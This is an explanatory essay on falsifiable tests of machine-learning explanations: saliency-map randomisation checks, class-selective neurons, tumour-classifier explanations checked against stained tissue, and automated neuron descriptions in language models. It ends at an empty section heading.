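The simplest saliency map shows a gradient. Let S be the network's score for one class on an image with pixel values x₁ to xₙ. The gradient is the list of numbers

∂S/∂x₁, …, ∂S/∂xₙ,

each of which gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A computer finds them by backpropagation, which works backwards from the score through the layers and multiplies by the weights on the way.

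Suppose an image has just two pixels, with values 2 and 1, and the network computes a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and S = 2a₁ − 3a₂. Both units are active, so the gradient of S is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pixel and 2 + 3 = 5 for the second. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that gives cleaner pictures, sets any negative signal to zero as it passes back through a unit. Here it discards the −3, and the map becomes (2, 2). If the output weights change from 2 and −3 to 1 and −0.5, the gradient map changes from (−1, 5) to (0.5, 1.5), but the guided map changes only from (2, 2) to (1, 1). The two guided maps look the same once rescaled for display.

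A heatmap of one photograph is a singular claim about that photograph. People trust it because they assume a general claim about the method, that its heatmaps depend on what the network has learned.

### Destroying what the network had learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested that assumption in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output until nothing learned was left. At each step they recomputed the maps for the same images and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

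Second, they shuffled the training labels of the digits and the clothing and trained new networks to match more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the maps are unrelated, and computed it with and without the signs of the map values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on the direction of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs, and each of the four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero.

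| Method | How it makes the map | After the weights were randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the score with each pixel | Map changed: pass |
| GradCAM | Activations of the last layer that keeps the image's layout, weighted by gradients | Map changed: pass |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs scrambled, outline still visible: mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference | Signs scrambled, outline still visible: mixed |
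| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without the negative signals | No change: fail |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | No change: fail |

In the mixed cases, the signed rank correlation on Inception v3 fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the heatmap several randomization steps later. Both methods multiply another quantity by the input image, so the image remains visible in the heatmap.

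Shuffling the labels gave similar results. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero changed too, but it still marked most of the digit as relevant, so a person could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

As a control, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness and uses no network or training data. Its pictures looked strikingly like the guided backpropagation maps. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance using a one-layer network that slides a small filter over the image. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units fire. The same units fire throughout a uniform region, so the map is flat there, but the pattern changes at an edge, so the map shows a line. A map from an untrained network can therefore show a convincing outline.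 In a medical example, guided backpropagation maps from a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays were virtually indistinguishable from those produced by the same network with random weights.

### What the result refutes

These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps always depend on what the model has learned. In them, a trained network and one with random weights gave the same map, a counterexample that anyone can reproduce.

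Such a map can still mark the right pixels. If a network recognises a bird by its outline, a map of the outline is correct, but only by luck. The viewer would have seen the same map if the network had learned nothing, so the map is no evidence of what the network uses. For the same reason, checking that a map looks plausible is not a severe test in Popper's sense.

Passing the randomisation tests establishes less than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, a program that ignored the network and output new random noise each time would pass.

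### Objections to the test

Adebayo and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion, that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". Yona and Greenfeld (2021) gave counterexamples in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map should highlight it, and the map of an untrained network may well highlight it too. The two maps then agree because of the task, even if the method is sensitive to the model.

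Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where they knew what a correct map would show. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy, and the guided backpropagation maps highlighted the right object for each. In another task, they paired photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always labelled the pair by the member of the first group. Maps from a network that reached about 77 per cent accuracy highlighted only the espresso, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both objects. Yona and Greenfeld relied on comparing example maps by eye, but the difference between one highlighted object and two is easy to see. There are now counterexamples to both universal claims, that guided backpropagation always depends on what the model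 learned and that it never does.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the similarity scores. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, which makes the factor small, and a small score after randomisation counts as a good result. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise. The gradient method may therefore owe some of its good score to noisy maps, and the test cannot separate this from real sensitivity to the weights.

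They also argued that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained correlated with the original ones. This is Duhem's problem again, because the test assumes that the new weights changed what the network computes. The objection is weaker against the X-ray example, where every weight was random.

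Binder and colleagues (2022, preprint version) also ran a different test, which produced their hardest finding to reconcile with the 2018 verdict. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that a map rated highest and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation was substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients at finding regions that mattered. But blurring tests also rest on auxiliary assumptions. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, their results depend on how large the altered regions are, what replaces them, and which class's score the researcher measures. Binder and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the randomisation test only to check whether a map responds to the weights, and not to rank the methods whose maps do.

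Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. The other drops the comparison and measures how much more disordered the map becomes when all the weights are random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

With the entropy version, guided backpropagation overtook the gradient methods. Hedström and colleagues also scored how consistently each test behaved under small and large disturbances, where 1 is the best possible score. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74, so neither is very reliable. All ten methods they tried changed at least a little under randomisation, and they counted all ten as passing the yes-or-no test.

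The verdict therefore depends on how one measures change and on how small a change counts as none. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that hardly changed after randomisation by one measure, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.963. But only 10.9 per cent of the patches in its most important tenth were the same as before, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Researchers still use the test, sometimes with reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, treats it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings.

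The criticism does not refute the original counterexamples, so we should still reject the claim that guided backpropagation reliably shows what a model has learned. We should suspend judgement about which method gives the most faithful maps, because the tests give conflicting results.

### Leavitt and Morcos on vague hypotheses

Methods like these became popular before anyone ran such a simple control. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blamed a habit of trusting intuition. They wrote that researchers produced attractive pictures, seldom measured anything, and rarely said what result would have shown them wrong. The workshop version by Morcos and Leavitt opens with a warning from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* about easy confirmations.

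They also complained that few researchers checked whether explanations help people, and cited two studies that did. In one, saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers to questions about an image, and in the other the maps helped only weakly.

Leavitt and Morcos's second example is the selective neuron, a unit that responds much more to some inputs than to others. Researchers had found units that seemed to respond to cat faces or to the sentiment of a text, and it was easy to assume that models relied on these units to perform their tasks. Leavitt and Morcos work through four versions of one such hypothesis.

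| Version | Hypothesis | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing, until somebody defines "foundation" |
| Weak | If feature selectivity is important, the network will contain feature-selective neurons | Selectivity that is important in a network without selective neurons |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy | Selectivity that is necessary although accuracy holds up after the ablation |
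| Strong | If selectivity in single neurons is necessary, ablating neurons selective for, say, curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, ablating a "curve" direction will do more damage than ablating single neurons | On the first alternative, no loss on round objects, or a loss unrelated to selectivity. On the second, a direction whose removal does no more damage than removing single neurons |

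The weak version can fail, but we would learn almost nothing from its success, because a network might contain selective neurons it doesn't use, and some will appear by chance. The average version is better because it predicts the result of an intervention. The researcher would also have to ablate unselective neurons as a control.

The strong version predicts which images the network will do worse on and by how much, and it tests two rival accounts against each other. By Popper's standard it is the best of the four because it rules out the most. It still needs a rule for when to reject it, because no real network will show an exactly proportional loss. Leavitt and Morcos also say that this version distinguishes whether selectivity is necessary from whether it is sufficient. That seems too generous, since both experiments remove something, and they say themselves that ablating single neurons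 cannot show sufficiency.

### Do networks need selective neurons?

The evidence they review mostly concerns class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response varies between the classes a network distinguishes. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated single units and found that highly selective ones were no more important than units with no obvious preference, and perhaps less important. Amjad and colleagues confirmed this for single units the same year, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they ablated many units together. Several units in a network can do the same job, so removing just one may reveal little.

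Results from language models are also mixed. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it. But Dalvi and colleagues, also in 2019, found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos list Dalvi's result among those that cast doubt on the importance of single neurons, although it seems to support their importance.

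Ablating a neuron also cannot show whether a network could have learned the task without such neurons, because the network was trained with the neuron in place and its other weights depend on it. In a separate study in 2020, Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised class selectivity during training, so that the network had to learn the task while keeping its neurons unselective. They found that networks largely did not need class selectivity, and that reducing it could improve accuracy. In a follow-up study, less selective networks were also more robust to naturalistic corruption of their input images.

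These experiments are good grounds for rejecting the claim that networks must learn class-selective neurons to perform well, because a network that performs well without them is a counterexample. They do not show whether an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, relies on its class-selective neurons. They also do not settle the strong hypothesis about curves, because a neuron that responds to curves may fire on wheels, oranges and faces alike, and so have little class selectivity even though it is highly selective for curves.

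## A tumour classifier whose explanation was tested on the tissue

Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to say what result would show an explanation wrong. In *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models* (Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues, 2022), a group around the bioinformatician Axel Mosig at Ruhr University Bochum made this requirement part of the definition of an explanation, then tested an explanation on slices of human bowel. The explanation's hypothesis is about the tissue that the network's input came from, so a pathologist can check it under a microscope.

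### An explanation as a hypothesis about the sample

The definition separates a sample from the data that someone measures on it. The sample is a physical thing, such as a slice of tissue on a slide, and x is an image of it. An ordinary classifier computes a label y from x. Schuhmacher and colleagues require a further output h that a person can interpret, such as a heatmap, so that

f(x) = (y, h).

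An explanation is then a falsifiable hypothesis that connects h with the sample. "The bright parts of the heatmap are tumour" is an explanation, while the heatmap alone is not, because the statement predicts what a different examination of the same slice will find. Schuhmacher and colleagues call that examination a secondary experiment. They cite Popper for this way of testing and contrast it with the usual practice of asking an expert whether the heatmap looks right.

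So far, h need not have anything to do with y. Suppose a hospital joins two programs, one that labels slides and one that outlines tumours. The outlines could be perfect, and the hypothesis about them true, while the other program labels slides by the handwriting on the glass. Schuhmacher and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of explanation, which they call intermediary. Here the network computes h from the image and then computes the label from h alone:

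h = f(x), y = g(h).

The image can now affect the label only by changing h. Most saliency maps do not meet this condition, because a separate program produces them after the network has computed its label.

### A network that has to draw a map first

The Bochum network, CompSegNet, meets the condition. Its input comes from an infrared microscope, which measures how strongly the tissue absorbs light at 427 wavelengths and so gives a chemical fingerprint at every pixel. A U-Net, a common type of network for outlining things in images, turns a patch of 256 by 256 pixels into an activation map of the same size, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. A single "pooling neuron" then averages the map over the pixels that contain tissue. If the average is a, the output is

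y = a / 0.05 if a ≤ 0.05,
y = 1 if 0.05 < a ≤ 0.95,
y = (1 − a) / 0.05 if a > 0.95.

An average of 0.5 gives an output of 1, while averages of 0.02 and 0.98 both give 0.4. Training pushes the output towards 1 on patches from cancer samples and towards 0 on patches from cancer-free ones. Without the last line of the formula, the network could reach the target output on cancer patches by marking all of every patch as tumour. A further penalty discourages activation on bare glass and anywhere in cancer-free tissue.

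The training data don't mark where the tumour is. To classify samples correctly, the network has to activate on something that cancer samples contain and cancer-free samples lack. Schuhmacher and colleagues hypothesised that it would activate on tumour and tumour-associated tissue.

The researchers used 100 samples from patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer and 100 cancer-free samples, all from a national registry. Half of each group went into training, a quarter into choosing the settings and a quarter into the final test, and no patient appeared in more than one part. The researchers describe the training as using sample labels only, which slightly understates the help the network had in locating tumour tissue. It never received an outline, but a pathologist had picked the cancer patches from stained sections so that each contained at least 20 per cent tumour-related tissue.

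### Staining the same slices

Infrared microscopy leaves the tissue unaltered, so the researchers could stain the same slices afterwards with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard dyes of pathology. A pathologist then outlined the tumour-associated regions. The researchers also moved the network's window across whole slides, counted a pixel as active if its value exceeded 0.628, and classified a slide as cancerous if more than 5 per cent of its tissue was active. This rule found every cancer slide and correctly cleared 98.2 per cent of the cancer-free ones (its specificity), with an overall accuracy of 99.1 per cent.

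To compare the map with the pathologist's outline, they used the Dice score. For two regions A and B it is

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Over 25 test slides the score averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.18. In their 2021 preprint of the same title, they had stained only three slides and reported scores above 0.5 on all of them. With a spread of 0.18, some of the 25 probably scored lower.

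The active area consistently lay inside the outline, so the mismatch was mostly area that the outline included and the map left out. A map that lies inside the outline and scores 0.63 covers only about 46 per cent of the outlined area. On one slide the researchers enlarged two regions that the pathologist had marked as tumour-associated and the network had left blank.

Schuhmacher and colleagues partly blame the outlines. Infrared microscopy requires slides that give poorer stained images, which are harder to annotate, and the pathologist had outlined generously, including areas of connective tissue and immune cells that contained no tumour cells. By Popper's rule, this excuse is acceptable if it leads to new tests, and it does. They suggest cutting out the active areas with a laser and sequencing them to see whether tumour mutations accumulate there. If sequencing the blank areas inside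 the outline revealed just as many mutations, that would show the network had missed real tumour.

The pooling formula may be another reason for the blank areas. It gives the full output for any average between 0.05 and 0.95, so once the network has detected some of the tumour, detecting the rest does not increase the output.

The researchers also trained the same design on ordinary stained images. The resulting maps marked too much tissue on two of the three slides shown and missed part of the tumour on the third. The average Dice score over ten slides was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a heatmap computed afterwards from a conventional classifier. The researchers note that the stain could not serve as an independent test of these maps, because the network had received it as input.

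### What survived

"Activation corresponds to tumour" combines two universal claims, that all active tissue is tumour-associated and that all tumour-associated tissue is active. The blank areas contradict the second claim, unless the outlines are wrong. The first is also false if taken strictly, because a specificity below 100 per cent means that on at least one cancer-free slide, more than 5 per cent of the tissue was active.

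The weaker claim that activation falls almost entirely on tumour-associated tissue did survive the test, which could easily have refuted it. If the network had learned some trace of how hospitals prepare cancer samples, for example, there would have been no reason to expect the active areas to fall inside the outlines. We can accept the claim for now, for tissue prepared in this way. The test would have been more severe if the researchers had said beforehand what Dice score would count as failure. They also chose the final network partly by inspecting its maps, which makes the agreement a little less surprising.

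The formula alone proves that the label depends only on the average of the map. It does not show what makes a pixel active, because a U-Net computes each value from a wide surrounding area. The network might respond to altered connective tissue at the tumour's edge and fill in the middle, or to a chemical change that accompanies tumours without being part of them. The stained slices would look the same either way. They show where the network is active, but we should suspend judgement about which part of the input made it so.

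Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, recommend testing such hypotheses with several different secondary experiments. They compare this to the discovery of Brownian motion, when Robert Brown tried living, dead and inorganic particles to make sure the movement was not an artefact of one material. They also report that pathologists' AI studies often contain explanations that researchers could test on the tissue but largely have not. More experiments of this kind would reveal more about what lies under the active areas, but not what caused the activation, because none of them changes the network's input.

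Boge and Mosig are wary of explanations of how a sample would have to differ to get another label, because nobody can produce a patient with altered tissue. This makes it hard to test whether the label is medically right, but a researcher can test what the model relies on by altering just the image.

### Taking the tumour out of the image

In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a tumour classifier's explanation with a method called HIPPO. It applies to the most common design for classifying whole slides, which cuts a slide into thousands of patches, turns each into a list of numbers with a large pretrained network, and takes a weighted average of the lists. The weights are called attention, and researchers often display them as a heatmap of which patches mattered. Because the model treats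 the patches as an unordered collection, HIPPO can remove some or add others from another slide, and the result is still a valid input. This avoids covering regions with grey boxes, which might confuse the model.

Researchers used six pretrained networks to build classifiers that detect breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. The best classifier, built on the network UNI, got all 129 test slides right. The researchers then removed every patch that touched the tumour in the 49 positive slides. A classifier that relies on tumour should now call all of them negative, but this one still called 13 positive. When they also removed a margin of about a millimetre around the tumour, the share of these slides it called negative rose from 73% to 88%. Pasting the ring of tissue from around a tumour into healthy slides produced a positive result for 10 of the 49 tumours.

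These slides are counterexamples to the claim that the classifier predicts cancer only when tumour is present. The annotators may have missed tumour cells in the rings, but that is less likely for rings that began a quarter of a millimetre outside the outline, and 7 of those still produced a positive result. The converse claim, that any amount of tumour is enough for a positive result, also failed. When the researchers added a single small patch of tumour to each of 80 healthy slides, the UNI classifier missed it in 33.

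In the experiment that matters most for the Bochum study, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues planted a shortcut. They put a blue square on every negative slide, as if a pathologist had marked it with a pen, and trained a new classifier. It scored perfectly on test slides marked the same way. Its attention map highlighted the tumours, but removing them did not change its predictions, so it was evidently relying on whether there was a blue square.

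If someone had stained that tissue to test the hypothesis "high attention marks tumour", the hypothesis would have survived even though the classifier's label did not depend on the tumour. Attention is not an intermediary in Schuhmacher and colleagues' sense, because the label depends on the contents of the patches as well as their weights. A patch with a high weight can therefore do almost nothing to distinguish one label from the other. CompSegNet cannot fail in quite this way, since its label comes from the map alone. Its map could still be active on tumour for the wrong reason, and an experiment like HIPPO's, which replaces the tumour with healthy tissue, would help to test for that.

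Attention maps also did worse than expected on prognosis. In 30 of 67 melanoma slides that a model rated high-risk, the patches with the most attention lowered the predicted risk. HIPPO's search found patches that always raised it, but the comparison favours HIPPO because its search selects patches by measuring their effect on the prediction.

Attention can still suggest hypotheses. One classifier missed a tumour on a slide where its attention was concentrated on fat. The researchers guessed that the fat had caused the miss, and when they removed it, the classifier found the tumour. They then added the same fat to 48 other positive slides. Depending on the classifier, this turned only one to five correct results into misses, so the explanation did not hold as a general rule.

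*CAR-MIL* (2026) found similar evidence using synthetic data in which the relevant patches were known. If attention measured importance, removing the patches that a standard model gave most attention should have steadily lowered its confidence, but it did not. Practice has changed only in part. In January 2026, *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* treated attention maps as preliminary and used HIPPO to test whether tumour was necessary and sufficient for a model's predictions. In November, *Instance causal multiple instance learning for whole slide image classification* still presented the high-attention regions as playing the more critical role.

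HIPPO removes or adds whole patches, so it cannot separate tumour cells from whatever else is in the same patch, and some of the resulting slides could not have come from a patient. *SCALE* (2026) describes a finer intervention that edits the appearance of the tissue and extends the edits from small regions to whole slides.

### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Removing tissue tests whether a region matters, but explanations in pathology often include more, such as which features raise a score and which lower it. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language that predicts a model's output on a stated range of inputs. They want it to be open to criticism, hard to vary without losing its predictive power, and independent of the authority of whoever proposed it.

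Their example is a published model that rates the risk from colorectal cancer. They conjectured from its developers' analyses that the model gives higher scores to patches with disorderly tumour, tumour invading fat, or an aggressive border between tumour and connective tissue, and lower scores to patches with well-ordered tissue or organised immune cells. They then looked for counterexamples, or "black swans", by finding places on a whole slide where a small shift of the patch would bring in one of these features and recording the score at three overlapping positions.

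Fat among the tumour cells consistently raised the score, as predicted. But healthy glands also raised it and often received very high scores, which is good reason to reject the part of the explanation about glands. Immune cells raised the score in the example shown but were associated with low scores in many other places, so the example refutes only the claim that they always lower it. Shifting a patch is also a rough intervention, because it brings in tissue on one side and removes tissue on the other.

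Schirris and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to compare whole explanations. GPT-4o described each of 132 patches in words, then used the description and the explanation to predict whether the risk model's score would be high or low. They evaluated these predictions by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-scoring patch gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen low-scoring one, with ties counting half.

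| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | The 29 most extreme patches |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour lowers it | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| Tumour raises it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |

The top two rows are controls, the best part of the design. If GPT-4o had ignored the explanation and judged the risk from its own medical knowledge, the reversed explanation would have scored as well as the normal one, but it scored far below chance. The camel row shows roughly how an irrelevant explanation scores. On the full set that is 0.55, uncomfortably close to the 0.62 of the serious explanations.

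The detailed explanation did no better than the one-line version, so the test gives no grounds for choosing between them. The problem may be the explanation, the division into just "high" and "low", or GPT-4o's ability to read tissue, which newer models may well improve on. In their workshop slides, Schirris and colleagues count a wrong prediction as a falsification. By that standard, all four explanations were falsified, and the score only ranks them.

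A good score would not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Schirris and colleagues mention a classifier that seems to distinguish cows from camels but actually distinguishes meadows from deserts. The explanation that it recognises the animal would predict its output very well on ordinary photographs, where cows stand in meadows. The score would depend on whether the test included pictures that separate the two explanations, such as a cow in a desert.

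### Separating the hypothesis from its evidence

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, proposed in December 2025 that an explanation of part of a model should have two components. The hypothesis is a claim about what that part does, in words its audience can understand. The evidence is whatever verifies that the claim is true of the model, and it can be as technical as necessary. Suppose part of a model computes a risk from a patient's age as

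r(age) = b(age − 50)² + c,

with b greater than zero. The hypothesis might be "this part produces a U-shaped risk with its lowest point at 50". The evidence is that the derivative, 2b(age − 50), is zero at 50 and the second derivative, 2b, is positive. For parts too complicated for algebra, Merry and colleagues accept experiments such as ablation, while noting that unusual inputs might still behave differently.

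On this definition, an attention map is not an explanation because it contains no claim, but it can be evidence for one. The evidence must also be about the model rather than the world, so an explanation can be correct about a model that is wrong about medicine. This is almost the reverse of the Bochum approach, which requires a hypothesis about the tissue as well as the data. The two are compatible if we state the claims separately. "The label depends only on the average of the map" is about the model and follows from the pooling formula. "The map is active on tumour" relates the model to the tissue, and the stained slices support it. "Tumour cells cause the activation" is also about the model, but neither the formula nor the stain is evidence for it.

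The proposal's weak point is its standard of evidence. Merry and colleagues call a claim verifiable if the intended audience accepts some method of checking it as adequate. They defend this by comparing it to peer review, where standards also differ between fields. But many pathologists and engineers have accepted attention maps as adequate evidence of what a model relies on, and the classifier with the blue squares would have satisfied them.

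## Descriptions of neurons and features that meet counterexamples

Researchers who look inside language models usually explain a unit with a short phrase, such as "days of the week" or "words that start with S". The phrase abbreviates a claim about every input the model could receive. Written out, "this unit responds to C" becomes

for every input x, the unit fires on x if and only if x has C.

The strict claim that a unit fires if and only if the input has property C combines two universal claims, so it has two kinds of counterexample. The unit may fire on an input without C, or it may fail to fire on an input with C. One repeatable case of either kind refutes the strict claim.

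In practice, researchers count how often each kind occurs. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat the description as a forecast of when the neuron will fire, and define

precision = (inputs with C on which it fires) / (inputs with C),
recall = (inputs with C on which it fires) / (inputs on which it fires).

Precision falls when the unit stays silent on C, and recall falls when it fires without C. Researchers who instead treat the unit as a detector of C swap the two names. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is the same either way.

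Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that fires on pets and is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has a recall of 1, because everything the neuron fires on is an animal, but a precision of only 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both.

### Why the strongest activations make a weak test

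A researcher typically finds a description by running a large collection of inputs through the network, sorting them by the unit's activation, and looking for a common theme in the top ten or twenty. This is a sensible way to get a hypothesis, but it is a problem if she also uses the top inputs to test it, for example by asking volunteers whether they fit the description.

A researcher who tests a description only on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly cannot find an input that fits the description but leaves the unit silent. She also misses any weaker firing on other things. If she wrote the description from the same inputs, they were bound to fit it. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this procedure measures only recall, so it gives the description "animal" a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on pets. By Popper's standard it is hardly a test, because the researcher chose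 confirming cases in advance.

Oikarinen and colleagues also checked 18 ways of scoring descriptions, using an idea from the randomisation tests for heatmaps. They took the correct labels for a concept and either removed half of them at random or added extra ones. A usable score should fall in both cases. The only five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (a measure of overlap), and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, a popular shortcut.

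The theme can also depend on which texts the researcher used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meanings of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

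To see how common this was, they ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from single neurons, but only 14 per cent of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

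The controls were random sentences and random directions in the activation space. The annotators agreed on a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets from random directions, so a clear theme is not evidence that a neuron is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The annotators probably also imagined some of the patterns, since some annotators found them far more readily than others.

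A defender of the "song meanings" description could reply that only the highest activations count, and that the Wikipedia sentences may have activated the neuron less. This is possible in many cases, because the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38 per cent of comparisons between collections. But then the description depends on which collection contains the sentence that activates the neuron most, and a fifth collection could change it again.

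In 1.9 per cent of the pairings of a neuron with a word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance. The results verify the existential claim that some directions in BERT track something across collections, but they refute many of the particular descriptions that people would have given.

### Descriptions written and scored by GPT-4

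Reading the sentences that most activate a neuron is slow by hand, and Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read text marked with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and wrote a description of the neuron. Given only that description, GPT-4 then guessed the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

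OpenAI's team did this for all 307,200 neurons. Most descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them, which is close to the method Popper recommended. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description might do very badly on unusual text, because it only describes a correlation.

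Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. To look for silence on C, they had another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. To look for firing without C, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted. They checked the results by hand and left out ambiguous cases. These are some of the counterexamples:

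| Description | Fires as described | C without firing | Firing without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Colour words | "violet", "pink" | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about revamping a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | A sentence about twisting a doorknob |

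On average, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions had captured something about these neurons. But within this high-scoring group, GPT-4's own score did not predict which descriptions would do well, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

A description can score well and still be half wrong because GPT-4's score used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" alone, and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is

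1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5 per cent.

The mistake therefore goes unnoticed about 199 times out of 200. Huang and colleagues' method would easily catch it, because half the test sentences would contain "2001".

They counted any activation above zero as firing, which may be too low a threshold, because a score of 0.8 was meant to reflect only a neuron's strongest responses. A higher threshold might well remove many of the cases of firing without C. It could not remove any of the cases of C without firing, because a neuron that does not fire at a threshold of zero does not fire at any higher one. The low precision is therefore the more damaging result.

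Vague wording also makes these descriptions harder to test. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions in OpenAI's full set contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether firing on "mozzarella" counts as a success. Similarly, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. A vague description rules out less, so it escapes counterexamples that would count against a precise one. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in something like a programming language instead.

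They also tested whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with the ones they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most of the tasks they tried, swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Swapping neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better.

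No single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted on any task the researchers tried. They count this as evidence against the descriptions, which is fair for those tasks. However, "there is some task in which this neuron carries information about the year" is an existential claim, so a list of failed tasks cannot refute it.

### Sparse autoencoders and the word "short"

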